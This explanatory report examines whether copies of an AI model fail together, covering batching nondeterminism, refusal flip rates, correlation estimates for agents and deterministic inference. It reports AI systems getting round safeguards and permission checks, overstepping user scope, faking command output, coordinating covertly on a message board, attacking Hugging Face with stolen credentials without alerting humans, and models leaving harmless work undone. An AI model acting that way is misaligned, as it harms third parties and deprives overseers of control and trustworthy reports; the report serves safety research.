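The prompts and the scoring probably contributed too. About one in eight of Larsen's requests concerned copyright, the least stable topic, and Kadadekar's prompts had no such group. Larsen's judge could also label identical text differently from one run to the next, which a fixed scoring rule cannot do. Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B judge the responses from two of the models as well, and it disagreed with the first judge on 10.9% of them. That is more than four times the rate at which two greedy runs of Llama 3.1 8B disagreed, so the choice of judge can matter more than the variation between runs. When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the flip rate over all temperatures fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Nobody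 has reviewed Larsen's flips by hand, as a reviewer did for Kadadekar's.

Kadadekar's lower disagreement rates would imply a higher correlation. If those models also refused about 80% of harmful requests, a disagreement rate of 0.16% would mean ρ is above 0.99, and even the 2.39% rate of the most fragile of the 15 models would mean ρ is about 0.93.

### Batch prompting

Batch prompting is a different phenomenon with a confusingly similar name. A user puts several questions into one prompt, and the model answers them all in a single reply. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety in Batches?* that models sometimes answer a harmful question in a batch even though they reliably refuse it on its own.

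In server batching, the model never reads one user's text while answering another, so the other requests in a batch affect only the rounding. Batch prompting combines several requests into one prompt. This changes the input itself, so its effects are far larger and don't come from rounding. Every copy that receives the combined prompt reads the same text, so copies share the weakness that Kim and colleagues describe, and it is not evidence that server batching makes them differ.

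### Harm that nobody requested

Every refusal test starts with a request that the model should decline, so these tests miss failures that begin with an ordinary request, including some of the most worrying ones.

In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built 600 such tasks for agents that operate a computer. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. According to one page, the session is in a hot tub at 40 °C. According to another, the client is 22 weeks pregnant and has been advised to avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page contains a warning, so the agent can see the danger only by combining the two facts.

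General-purpose models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, took the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and whether it reasoned first. When the user added one sentence stating the hazard, the rates fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%. Claude and GPT models took harmful actions in at most 3.6% of runs, although three of their five configurations achieved this partly by leaving a lot of harmless work undone.

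A refusal test, like the version in which the user states the hazard, measures whether a model declines when someone points out the harm. Most of these models usually did, but the test provides little evidence about whether they will notice the harm themselves.

A related problem is that coding agents sometimes go beyond what the user authorised, even when the prompt contains no harmful request. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measured how often this happens. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey that covers this work, reports that removing an explicit statement of scope from the prompt raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%.

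Access to tools can also change which requests are borderline. Gupta and colleagues, whose comparison of chat refusals with tool calls appeared earlier, looked for a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. This pattern was weaker when tools were available in four of their five models, and a weaker pattern predicted unsafe tool calls in all five. A request that every copy firmly refuses in chat could therefore be borderline for an agent, or one that every copy carries out. The estimates of ρ from chat refusals may be too high or too low for agents' actions.

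Tests of unprompted harm rarely repeat each task enough times to fill this gap. Zhou and colleagues ran each version of a task once per model configuration. When they ran one model a second time, its overall rates stayed within two percentage points. That could happen if the same tasks failed both times, which would mean a ρ close to 1, or if entirely different tasks failed, which would mean much more independence.

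The same uncertainty applies to frontier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 evaluates harmful requests separately from concerning behaviour that the model initiates. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the company's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and sometimes launching other agents with permission checks disabled. Those cases could come from a few situations where every copy would do the same thing, or from scattered lapses that another copy would not repeat. The overall rate is consistent with both, and telling them apart would require rerunning the same situations many times.

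## How small differences grow in long answers and agent runs

Researchers have rerun many tasks in this way, usually to measure how reliably a model succeeds rather than how reliably it does harm. The results still bear on whether copies fail together, because accidental variation has more chance to grow in long tasks than in refusals. A model often commits to refusing in its first sentence, but a solution to a hard maths problem can run to thousands of tokens and a coding agent may call dozens of tools, so a change in one early token can affect many later steps.

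### What happens after a token flip

Until two copies choose different tokens, their contexts are identical and their logits differ only by rounding error. The decoder never replaces a token it has chosen, so once their choices differ, each copy calculates all its later logits from a context that includes its own choice. These different contexts can make the logits differ by far more than rounding error.

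Yuan and colleagues show where answers to one question diverge in BF16. Under one setup, the most likely next tokens were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. Under another, "have" was ahead of "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. Neither word determines whether the solution is right.

Whether the final answer changes depends less on what the flipped token means than on how consistently the model reaches that answer. A model that can reliably multiply 17 by 6 will reach 102 whether it starts with "First" or "Let's". If a model solves a problem only about half the time, almost any change of wording can lead it to work through the problem differently, and one version may contain a mistake that the other avoids. Yuan and colleagues give a flip from "the" to "that" as an example that may leave the result unchanged, but even that flip could change the answer to a problem the model solves inconsistently.

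### Different text, same answer

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) published an early measurement in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They ran five models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ten times each, at temperature zero with a fixed seed. They then counted the questions on which all ten responses matched, first as raw text and then by the option chosen. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o when each prompt included a few worked examples.

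| Task | Same text in all ten runs | Same option in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 46.0% | 99.6% |
| Ordering three objects by logic | 36.8% | 99.6% |
| Spotting a humorous edit of a name | 0% | 95.2% |
| Professional accounting | 4.6% | 66.7% |
| College maths | 0% | 50.0% |

In the first three rows, the answer hardly changed even though the text varied a great deal. But in college maths, GPT-4o got 44 of the 100 questions right in every run, 44 in only some runs, and 12 in none.

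Longer responses agreed less often, both in their text and in the option chosen. Length may not be the only cause, because harder questions tend to get longer responses, and accuracy also fell as responses grew longer. All five models ran on servers that other companies controlled. When Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its output was deterministic, which fits the batching explanation.

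GPT-4o is now an old model, but a more recent study also found that wording varied more than meaning. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) collected 50 outputs for each input in several data-processing workloads. The wording differed about 1% to 7% of the time, but a judge model rated the meaning as the same more than 99% of the time.

Larger models may also give more stable answers. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama-3.3-70B chose the same option at least nine times on 98% of questions, compared with 79% for the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B. The variation between runs came mainly from random sampling, but a model that chooses the same option despite random sampling should also do so despite rounding error.

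### Long chains of reasoning

Yuan and colleagues tested longer answers in twelve settings, covering every combination of two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Two of their four models reason at length before answering and could write up to 32,768 tokens. The other two could write up to 2,048. All four have 7 to 8 billion parameters and used greedy decoding.

The table gives the results in BF16 for MATH500 (500 maths problems) and AIME'24 (30 harder competition problems). An answer counts as diverged if its text differed in any of the twelve settings. The last two columns give the standard deviation of the model's score across the settings.

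| Model | MATH500 answers that diverged | Spread on MATH500 | Spread on AIME'24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 99.6% | 1.0 points | 9.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 100% | 1.6 points | 4.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90.2% | 0.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.6% | 0.9 points | 1.9 points |

At higher precision, answers diverged much less often and later. For the first model on MATH500, the paper's main text reports divergence of over 90% in BF16 and only 2.2% in FP32. The appendix, which supplies the figures in the table, gives 5.8% for FP32. On average, answers diverged at token 65 in BF16, 395 in FP16 and 1,826 in FP32.

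A stable score does not prove that a model solved the same problems each time, because gains on some problems can cancel losses on others. The spread does allow a rough estimate of how many results changed. Let *p* be the chance that the model solves a given problem under a randomly chosen setting. The result on that problem has variance p(1 − p). If the *N* problems vary independently of one another, the score has variance

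s² = average of p(1 − p) ÷ N

Two settings disagree on a problem with probability 2p(1 − p), by the earlier formula. The average over all problems is 2Ns². For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500, this is 2 × 500 × 0.0104², or about 11%. For the other three models it ranges from 7% to 25%. Most changes in the text therefore didn't affect whether the answer was correct, but a noticeable minority of problems seem to have switched between right and wrong.

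The 9-point spread on AIME'24 needs more caution. The test has 30 problems worth 3.3 points each, so the spread amounts to fewer than three problems. If results varied independently from problem to problem, the expected spread would be at most 9.1 points, reached when the model has a one-half probability of solving each problem. The spread is a standard deviation across twelve settings, which makes it uncertain by about a fifth, so chance probably inflated it. Much of it came from the runs on four L40S cards, where changing the batch size alone gave a spread of 13.5 points, compared with 3.3 points on two cards of the same type.

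Answer length also varied. On AIME'24, the length of the same model's answer to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across the settings, compared with about 210 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This may be one way a harmless flip leads to a wrong answer, since a model that writes a longer answer can reach the token limit before it gives its result.

### Agents that write software

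An agent's early choices affect its own text and also determine what its tools return. If one copy opens a file and another searches a folder, the two copies then read different things.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report the largest study of repeated agent runs in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project and automated tests check the fix. They paired each of three models with each of two scaffolds, the programs that pass a model's commands to its tools and return the results. Each pair attempted every task ten times at the temperature the model's developers recommend and ten times at temperature zero. The 60,000 runs averaged about 31 tool calls each.

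The table gives the mean success rate over ten passes through the benchmark, with the standard deviation in percentage points.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
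| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Greedy decoding did not reduce the spread in any row. In four rows the spread was larger at temperature zero, though with only ten passes those increases could be chance. In the refusal tests, by contrast, labels varied less under greedy decoding than under sampling.

The position of the first difference helps to explain this. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median first divergence between two runs came at token 5 with sampling and at token 56 at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B on the same scaffold, it came at token 9 with sampling and at token 32 at temperature zero. Removing the random draw delayed the divergence by a few dozen tokens, but it still happened near the start of the run.

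It is also plausible that rounding error caused these figures, since at the highest flip rate in the earlier table, half of all answers would contain a flip by about token 54.

Setting the temperature to zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's success rate by 11 to 15 percentage points but barely changed Devstral-2's. Changing the temperature can therefore alter the average failure rate as well as how failures are spread among copies.

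### A phrase that preceded opposite outcomes

Bjarnason and colleagues closely compared two runs in which Qwen3-32B, on nano-agent at temperature zero, had to change a class called Paginator in Django, a widely used web framework. Both runs produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued with a plan to search for the Paginator class, and the other with a plan to check the Django source code.

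The first run guessed the file's path and searched only there. It found the right file but inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax. The second run searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code, put the method in the right place and passed the tests.

The runs split before either had called a tool, so a difference in tool output cannot have started the split. It is harder to show that the phrase caused the failure, because later flips probably occurred too, and the first run might have recovered if one of them had gone differently. A researcher could separate these effects by restarting the agent many times from each version of token 94 and comparing the success rates. Bjarnason and colleagues do not report such a test.

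An agent's early mistake can persist in the systems it has changed as well as in its text. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to set up a client's accounts in business software. It entered the client as an individual instead of a company, then attached two invoices, a payment and a journal entry to that record. A balance report later showed the expected total, and the agent took this as confirmation. The agent lost 1 point out of 33 for the mistaken record and another 9 on checks that depended on it.

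This mistake was probably not random, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also created the wrong kind of customer on the same form. If every copy makes the same mistake at the start, the mistake can grow through a long task without making the copies any less alike.

### A rough correlation for one agent

Bjarnason and colleagues do not calculate ρ, but their results allow two rough estimates of it for Devstral-2 on R2E-Gym at temperature zero. Both estimates use task success as the outcome.

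The first uses the spread between passes:

1. The standard deviation was 1.7 points over 500 tasks, so two runs disagree on about 2 × 500 × 0.017² = 0.289 of the tasks, or 29%.
2. The mean success rate was 35.4%, so independent runs would disagree on 2 × 0.354 × 0.646 = 0.457, or 46%.
3. The correlation is ρ = 1 − 0.289 ÷ 0.457, or about 0.4.

The second uses the chance of at least one success in five tries, which was 60.3%. That chance would be 35.4%, the same as for a single try, if the runs always matched, and 89% (1 − 0.646⁵) if they were independent.

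Turning 60.3% into a correlation requires an assumption about how the chance of success varies between tasks. A common choice is the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its mean is a ÷ (a + b), and the resulting correlation is 1 ÷ (a + b + 1). With a = 0.354 and b = 0.646, the mean is 35.4% and ρ is 0.5. The chance that all five tries fail is then

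0.646 × (1.646 ÷ 2) × (2.646 ÷ 3) × (3.646 ÷ 4) × (4.646 ÷ 5) = 0.397

This leaves a 60.3% chance of at least one success, which matches the measured figure, so the second estimate of ρ is 0.5.

This agent fails 65% of tasks overall, but when one run fails a task, a second run fails it about 80% of the time. By the earlier formula, a thousand copies would count as only two or three independent ones. The refusal tests suggested even less independence for most models.

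The first estimate is the weaker of the two. With only ten passes, the standard deviation is so uncertain that any ρ from 0 to about 0.7 would fit, and the same method gives values from 0.07 to 0.69 for the six setups at temperature zero. The method also assumes that tasks vary independently within a pass. If a slow server lowered success on many tasks during one pass, the spread would grow and the method would underestimate ρ, even though a slow server is the kind of event that makes copies fail together.

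The second estimate depends on the shape of the beta distribution. Bjarnason and colleagues give enough detail to check that shape for two setups that used sampling.

| Setup | ρ from the spread | ρ from five tries | Predicted success in all five tries | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym, temperature 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 18% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent, temperature 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 50% | 49.1% |

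The predictions are close, so the beta distribution seems a reasonable approximation. It also fits GPT-4o's answers to the college maths questions. With ρ at about 0.6, it predicts that the model gets 45% of the questions right in all ten runs and 88% right in at least one. Atil and colleagues measured 44% and 88%.

Devstral-2 on R2E-Gym at temperature zero gained more from five tries than any of the other eleven setups, so it is a favourable case for independence between tries. In most of the other setups, the tries were probably more correlated.

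Mustahsan and colleagues ran web-searching agents 64 times on each question and found correlations (ρ) of 0.30 to 0.77. On the hardest level of GAIA, ρ was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5. The order reversed on a different set of questions that required searching several documents, with 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-5. GPT-5 answered more of those questions correctly, so a more capable model's runs are not always more correlated.

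They also found that experiments with few runs per question make copies look more alike than they are. With two runs, GPT-4o's correlation on the hardest level came out at 0.43 instead of 0.30.

### Tools, timing and hosted services

Rounding error is only one source of variation in these agent runs, so the estimates for Devstral-2 do not show how much independence rounding error alone provides. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview on their own servers but used Devstral-2 through its developer's hosted service, where outsiders cannot see what hardware is used or whether the software changed between runs.

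Tools also introduce differences between runs. A command may finish just before a time limit in one run and just after it in another, and a parallel file search may list the same results in a different order. Either event changes the agent's context, even without a near-tie between tokens. Mustahsan and colleagues counted any query that took longer than 120 seconds as wrong, so a network delay could turn a success into a failure.

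The early splits at temperature zero suggest that the model's own computation often starts the divergence, at least for the two models on local servers. They do not show how much each source of variation contributes to the final outcome. Measuring that would require repeated runs with batch-invariant kernels and the same tools. If the outcomes still varied, the variation would come from the tools or their timing.

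### From task success to harm

The correlation between runs in benchmark success is a poor guide to their correlation in harmful behavior. SWE-Bench-Verified includes many tasks near the limit of what these agents can do, where small differences easily change the result. Whether an agent deletes files without permission might depend just as much on small differences, or the agent might do it in every run of certain tasks.

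A brief search found no study that runs an agent repeatedly at temperature zero and reports how often the runs agree on doing harm. The closest is by Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero except for reasoning models, which do not offer that setting. Agents often completed a task in one run and failed it in another. They chose similar kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the paper attributes to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

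One of the two benchmarks simulates customer service, and a judge model checked those runs for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, wrong charges or refunds, missing identity checks, and giving in to customers who tried to get around the rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common, and the newest models broke the rules least. Rabanser and colleagues report these violations as rates, which, like Anthropic's monitoring figures, don't show whether the same tasks led to violations each time.

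Suppose an agent does harm in 1% of its runs. It might always do harm on one task in a hundred and never on the rest, in which case ρ is 1. Or it might do harm 10% of the time on ten tasks in a hundred and never on the rest, in which case ρ is about 0.09. Its success rate could be the same in both cases.

A developer could tell the two cases apart cheaply by rerunning only the tasks on which harm occurred. Let *r* be the fraction of these reruns that do harm again, and *m* the overall rate of harm. Then

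ρ = (r − m) ÷ (1 − m)

In the first case, all 40 reruns of harmful cases would be harmful again, compared with about four in the second. The developer would need to spread the reruns over time so that they do not share batches.

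## Shared causes that rounding error does not remove

Whether an agent repeats a harmful act when rerun depends largely on how much more probability the model assigns to that act than to the alternatives. Every copy gets this gap from the same weights, and rounding error can reverse it only where it is very small. This is the main reason to doubt that accidental variation will keep copies from failing together.

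### Strong preferences and near-ties

When Khan and R changed the shape of the computation in BF16, outputs departed from the reference only at logit gaps of 0.375 or less. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, one of which begins a harmful action. With a gap of 0.375, sampling at temperature 1 would pick the leading token 59% of the time. Rounding error of that size can therefore change the choice only when sampling would pick each token between about 41% and 59% of the time.

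| Chance of harm when sampling | Logit gap | Greedy copies |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.85, safe token ahead | None does harm |
| 45% | 0.20, safe token ahead | May differ |
| 55% | 0.20, harmful token ahead | May differ |
| 70% | 0.85, harmful token ahead | All do harm |
| 99% | 4.60, harmful token ahead | All do harm |

Outside that narrow band, p(x), the chance that a copy does harm on input *x*, is 0 or 1. A model that would do harm in 70% of sampled runs does it in every greedy run, just like one that would do it in 99%.

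The reply is that a long task contains many choices, and some of them will be close. Suppose an agent has to free up disk space, and its first step is a near-tie between reading a notes file and listing the largest folders. The notes say that some old backups are the only copies. Let *q* be the chance that the agent reads the notes first, h₁ the chance that it deletes the backups after reading them, and h₂ the chance that it deletes them otherwise. Then

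p(x) = q × h₁ + (1 − q) × h₂

If *q* is 0.5 and the agent deletes the backups only when it has not read the notes, p(x) is 0.5. A near-tie unrelated to harm then determines whether harm occurs. If the agent deletes the backups either way, h₁ and h₂ are both 1, so p(x) is also 1, however much the routes differ.

A longer task can also make copies' outcomes more alike. Suppose an agent has 50 chances to take a forbidden shortcut, with an independent 5% probability of taking it each time. The probability that it takes the shortcut at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, so about 92% of copies would do so, though at different points in the task. The number of close choices in a task therefore does not by itself determine whether copies fail together.

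### The "hot mess" study

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error repeats from run to run. Their study, part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, asks whether advanced AI will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal consistently. They gave models each question or task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

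error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average behaviour and the correct behaviour, and variance is the scatter around that average. Error-incoherence, *I*, is the share of error that comes from variance, so it is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time.

For a yes-or-no outcome, *I* translates directly into outcome correlation. If a run fails with probability *p*, bias² is p², variance is p(1 − p), and the two add up to *p*. Averaged over many tasks with an overall failure rate *m*, *I* is E[p(1 − p)] ÷ m, so

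ρ = 1 − I ÷ (1 − m)

When failures are rare, ρ is close to 1 − I. An incoherence of 0.9 and a failure rate of 1% give a ρ of 0.09, as in the earlier example of an agent that did harm 10% of the time on ten of every hundred tasks.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family up to 32 billion parameters. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired software in SWE-Bench-Verified, and answered questions about their attitudes to things like being shut down. On the software tasks, the researchers recorded which automated tests each of the 30 attempts passed.

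Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. To check whether this was only because hard questions take longer and produce more erratic mistakes, Hägele and colleagues split the responses to each question at their median length, and the attempts at each software task at their median number of actions. The longer responses were considerably more incoherent than the shorter ones, although about as accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4.

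As Qwen3 models grew larger, the incoherence of their errors fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

These results support the reply about long tasks and are consistent with earlier experiments, which suggested lower correlations for agents than for most refusals. They are much weaker evidence about rounding error, because the Qwen3 models sampled at temperature 0.6 and the paper states no temperature for the commercial models, which the researchers resampled through the developers' services. For the multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, the researchers also changed the worked examples in the prompt, using ten sets with three samples each, so some of the variance came from different inputs.

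Only one experiment used greedy decoding. In it, small models trained by the researchers imitated an algorithm that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. The researchers measured variance across 4,096 starting points, so the result does not show how rounding affects repeated runs from the same point.

Incoherence can also overstate how often copies avoid failing together. Suppose a model always gets a four-option question wrong but picks each of the three wrong options equally often. Its error on the Brier score, one of the study's three error measures, is 2, with 1.33 from bias² and 0.67 from variance. Incoherence is therefore one third, even though the copies always fail together.

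Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of an unintended goal. They make an exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake. If training rewards the wrong thing, a more capable model will pursue it more consistently, and bias will come to account for most of its error. This is the most worrying shared cause of failure among copies, because better training in the ordinary sense makes the failure more uniform.

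### Different models, same mistakes

Copies of a model share all their weights. Even models from different companies, which share no weights, often learn from similar data by similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters, using the answers of several hundred models on two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

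| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same basic architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair on Helm, a Llama model that can process images and a text-only relative, comes closer to being copies. When both were wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time.

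This measure differs from ρ because it counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it leaves out how often one fails where the other succeeds. The comparison with random choice also assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, and a badly worded option could attract models that have nothing in common. But a tempting wrong option is a shared cause of failure, just as the geometry was for the human programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

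Shared errors limit how much voting can help, as a legal benchmark shows. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Some of that loss comes from giving weaker models an equal vote.

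Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the models' agreement in rejecting them may not all be error.

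Replacing one model with another changes every weight, which is a far larger disturbance than rounding a sum differently. If errors remain correlated between different models, rounding error is unlikely to make them independent between copies of the same model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, many AI agents, most running the same model, took part in a real attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents collaborated instead.

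The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and many explored an internal server from which all the agents could install software. One found that it could create folders there and that other agents could read the folder names, so it used a folder name to ask for help. About 1,200 agents eventually used the server as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

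About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets and runs one of the leaderboards above. Most were looking for information about how ExploitGym scored their work. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. Across all 1,200 agents, 700 joined, or 58%, but that total includes agents that had stopped before the attack began. If each of the 533 had chosen separately, with a 58% chance of joining, about 311 would have joined rather than at least 480. The 700 are at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched.

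None of these fractions gives ρ, which compares copies that receive the same input, because the agents had different tasks, budgets and starting times and read one another's messages. Their decoding settings may not be public, so deliberate sampling could also account for some of the differences. The partial split shows that instances of one model did not all do the same thing under these varied conditions, but not that rounding error made any of them hold back.

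Similar agents facing similar obstacles sometimes arrived at the same forbidden solutions without contact with each other. The agent that founded the main message board did not know that another group had set up a different one about five hours earlier. Two agents introduced personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and METR believes that the second did not copy the first. At least three agents seem to have found ways to fake the recorded output of their own commands before another agent published the method that spread.

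The agents' written reasoning suggests that a shared aim mattered more than direct instructions. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 participants that joined at the peak. The classifiers found that 97 were interested in the scoring system, 25 had been assigned by another agent, and 21 wanted to help other agents. METR did not check these classifications in detail. One participant wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," giving both the shared obstacle and the example of others as reasons.

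A few agents did behave differently. One recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found no agent that tried to alert a human, though between three and six considered it.

A cleaner test would restart one agent many times from the moment it first read about the attack, with and without the messages from its peers. The runs with messages would show how much copies vary when their context is identical, and comparing them with the runs without messages would show how much the messages matter. METR could not run the main model, which OpenAI says it deactivated after the incident.

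### How diverged copies become alike again

When copies that have diverged receive the same message, their earlier differences may no longer matter if the message strongly affects their next choice. One copy may have spent an hour reading code while another ran tests, but both can follow the same instruction.

This can make independence a disadvantage. In the earlier case, 1,000 copies each had a 1% chance of doing harm, and the expected number that did harm was 10 at any correlation. Suppose instead that each copy has a 1% chance of finding a method for doing harm, that any copy that finds it posts it on the message board, and that 90% of the others then use it. If the copies always match, there is a 1% chance that they all find it, so the expected number is still 10. If they are independent, at least one will almost certainly find it, and the expected number rises to about 900.

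In rough outline, a single agent in the attack on Hugging Face found working credentials and, the next day, a way to get files from one of the company's servers. After another agent reproduced the method and posted it, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%.

Messages can also spread restraint. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent. Another agent, the one that had found the credentials, objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get access, and the first agent dropped the idea.

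Copies can influence one another without exchanging messages. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, distinguishes spread between agents from spread through a shared environment, such as a company's main code repository or a popular website. If a file in the repository leads a model to misbehave, every copy that opens it may misbehave in the same way. The text could come from an attacker, an accident, or an earlier copy. Anderson argues that this makes sudden, widespread failures possible even among agents with no lasting harmful goal and no plan to act together.

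It is unclear how strongly ideas spread between agents in this way. Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, so those that did may have been unusually receptive to what they read. Anderson also cites an experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues in which the risk from ideas passing between agents was easy to reduce, but suggests that realistic spread may be hard to simulate.

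Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, so that whatever misleads the agents is less likely to mislead the monitor. The study of correlated errors by Kim, Garg and colleagues supports this advice but also shows its limits. When they used one model to grade others, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company, but it also occurred with models from other companies.

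## Deterministic inference and the case for and against it

Monitoring agents with a different model deliberately adds variety, whereas most engineering work on variation at temperature zero tries to remove it. Several methods now succeed, though their overhead varies widely. If the variation did protect against joint failure, removing it would remove that protection too.

### Fixing the order of addition

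The most direct remedy is to replace the kernels for three operations with batch-invariant ones, which add a request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch.

- **Normalisation.** The kernel gives each list of numbers to one processing unit, which adds it up in the same way however many lists are waiting.
- **Matrix multiplication.** The kernel cuts long sums at the same fixed points in every batch.
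- **Attention.** The kernel either leaves the context whole or splits it into groups of a fixed size. With groups of four pages, the 36-page request from the earlier example has nine groups in any batch.

A model that runs on several GPUs also has to combine their partial results in a fixed order.

These kernels are slower because they lack the flexibility that keeps a GPU busy. On one matrix multiplication from Llama-3.1-8B, Gond and colleagues measured 527 trillion operations per second with the standard library and 194 trillion with a batch-invariant kernel from Thinking Machines Lab. A single deterministic request also slows every other request in its batch. Their server produced 931 tokens per second with eleven ordinary requests running at once, but only 415 when one of the eleven needed a deterministic answer, because all eleven then had to use the slower kernels.

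Two widely used open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, offer a deterministic mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the mode as beta, and SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists it as off by default. Estimates of the slowdown vary. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) put it at about 34% when SGLang's mode was new. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, measured between 1.6 and 10.3 times the usual time per token across both engines, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four GPUs. The worst figures come from tests in which requests arrived faster than the slowed engine could finish them and queued up.

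Xin and colleagues also found a method that slows inference much less. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and the variation comes from the engine, which chooses the kernel and its settings based on the batch. Their software, Detent, traces which values in that choice depend on the batch and replaces a few of them with constants. It then picks the fastest constants for the traffic the operator expects. With constants tuned for each level of load, the time per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times the usual figure, and every batch-invariance test passed. The tuning matters because constants chosen for short chats made one workload of long documents take about four times as long.

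### More precision, or a second look

Another approach leaves the order of operations alone and makes the rounding errors smaller. Running everything in FP32 does this, but Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty estimate that it takes roughly twice the memory and computation. Yuan and colleagues proposed LayerCast, which saves some of the memory by storing the weights in BF16 and converting them to FP32 just before each multiplication.

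Neither method guarantees identical answers. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured logit gaps at 2.6 million positions. About 1% were below 0.1, and about 0.01% were below 0.001. Making the error ten times smaller therefore makes flips about ten times rarer, but only exact agreement eliminates them.

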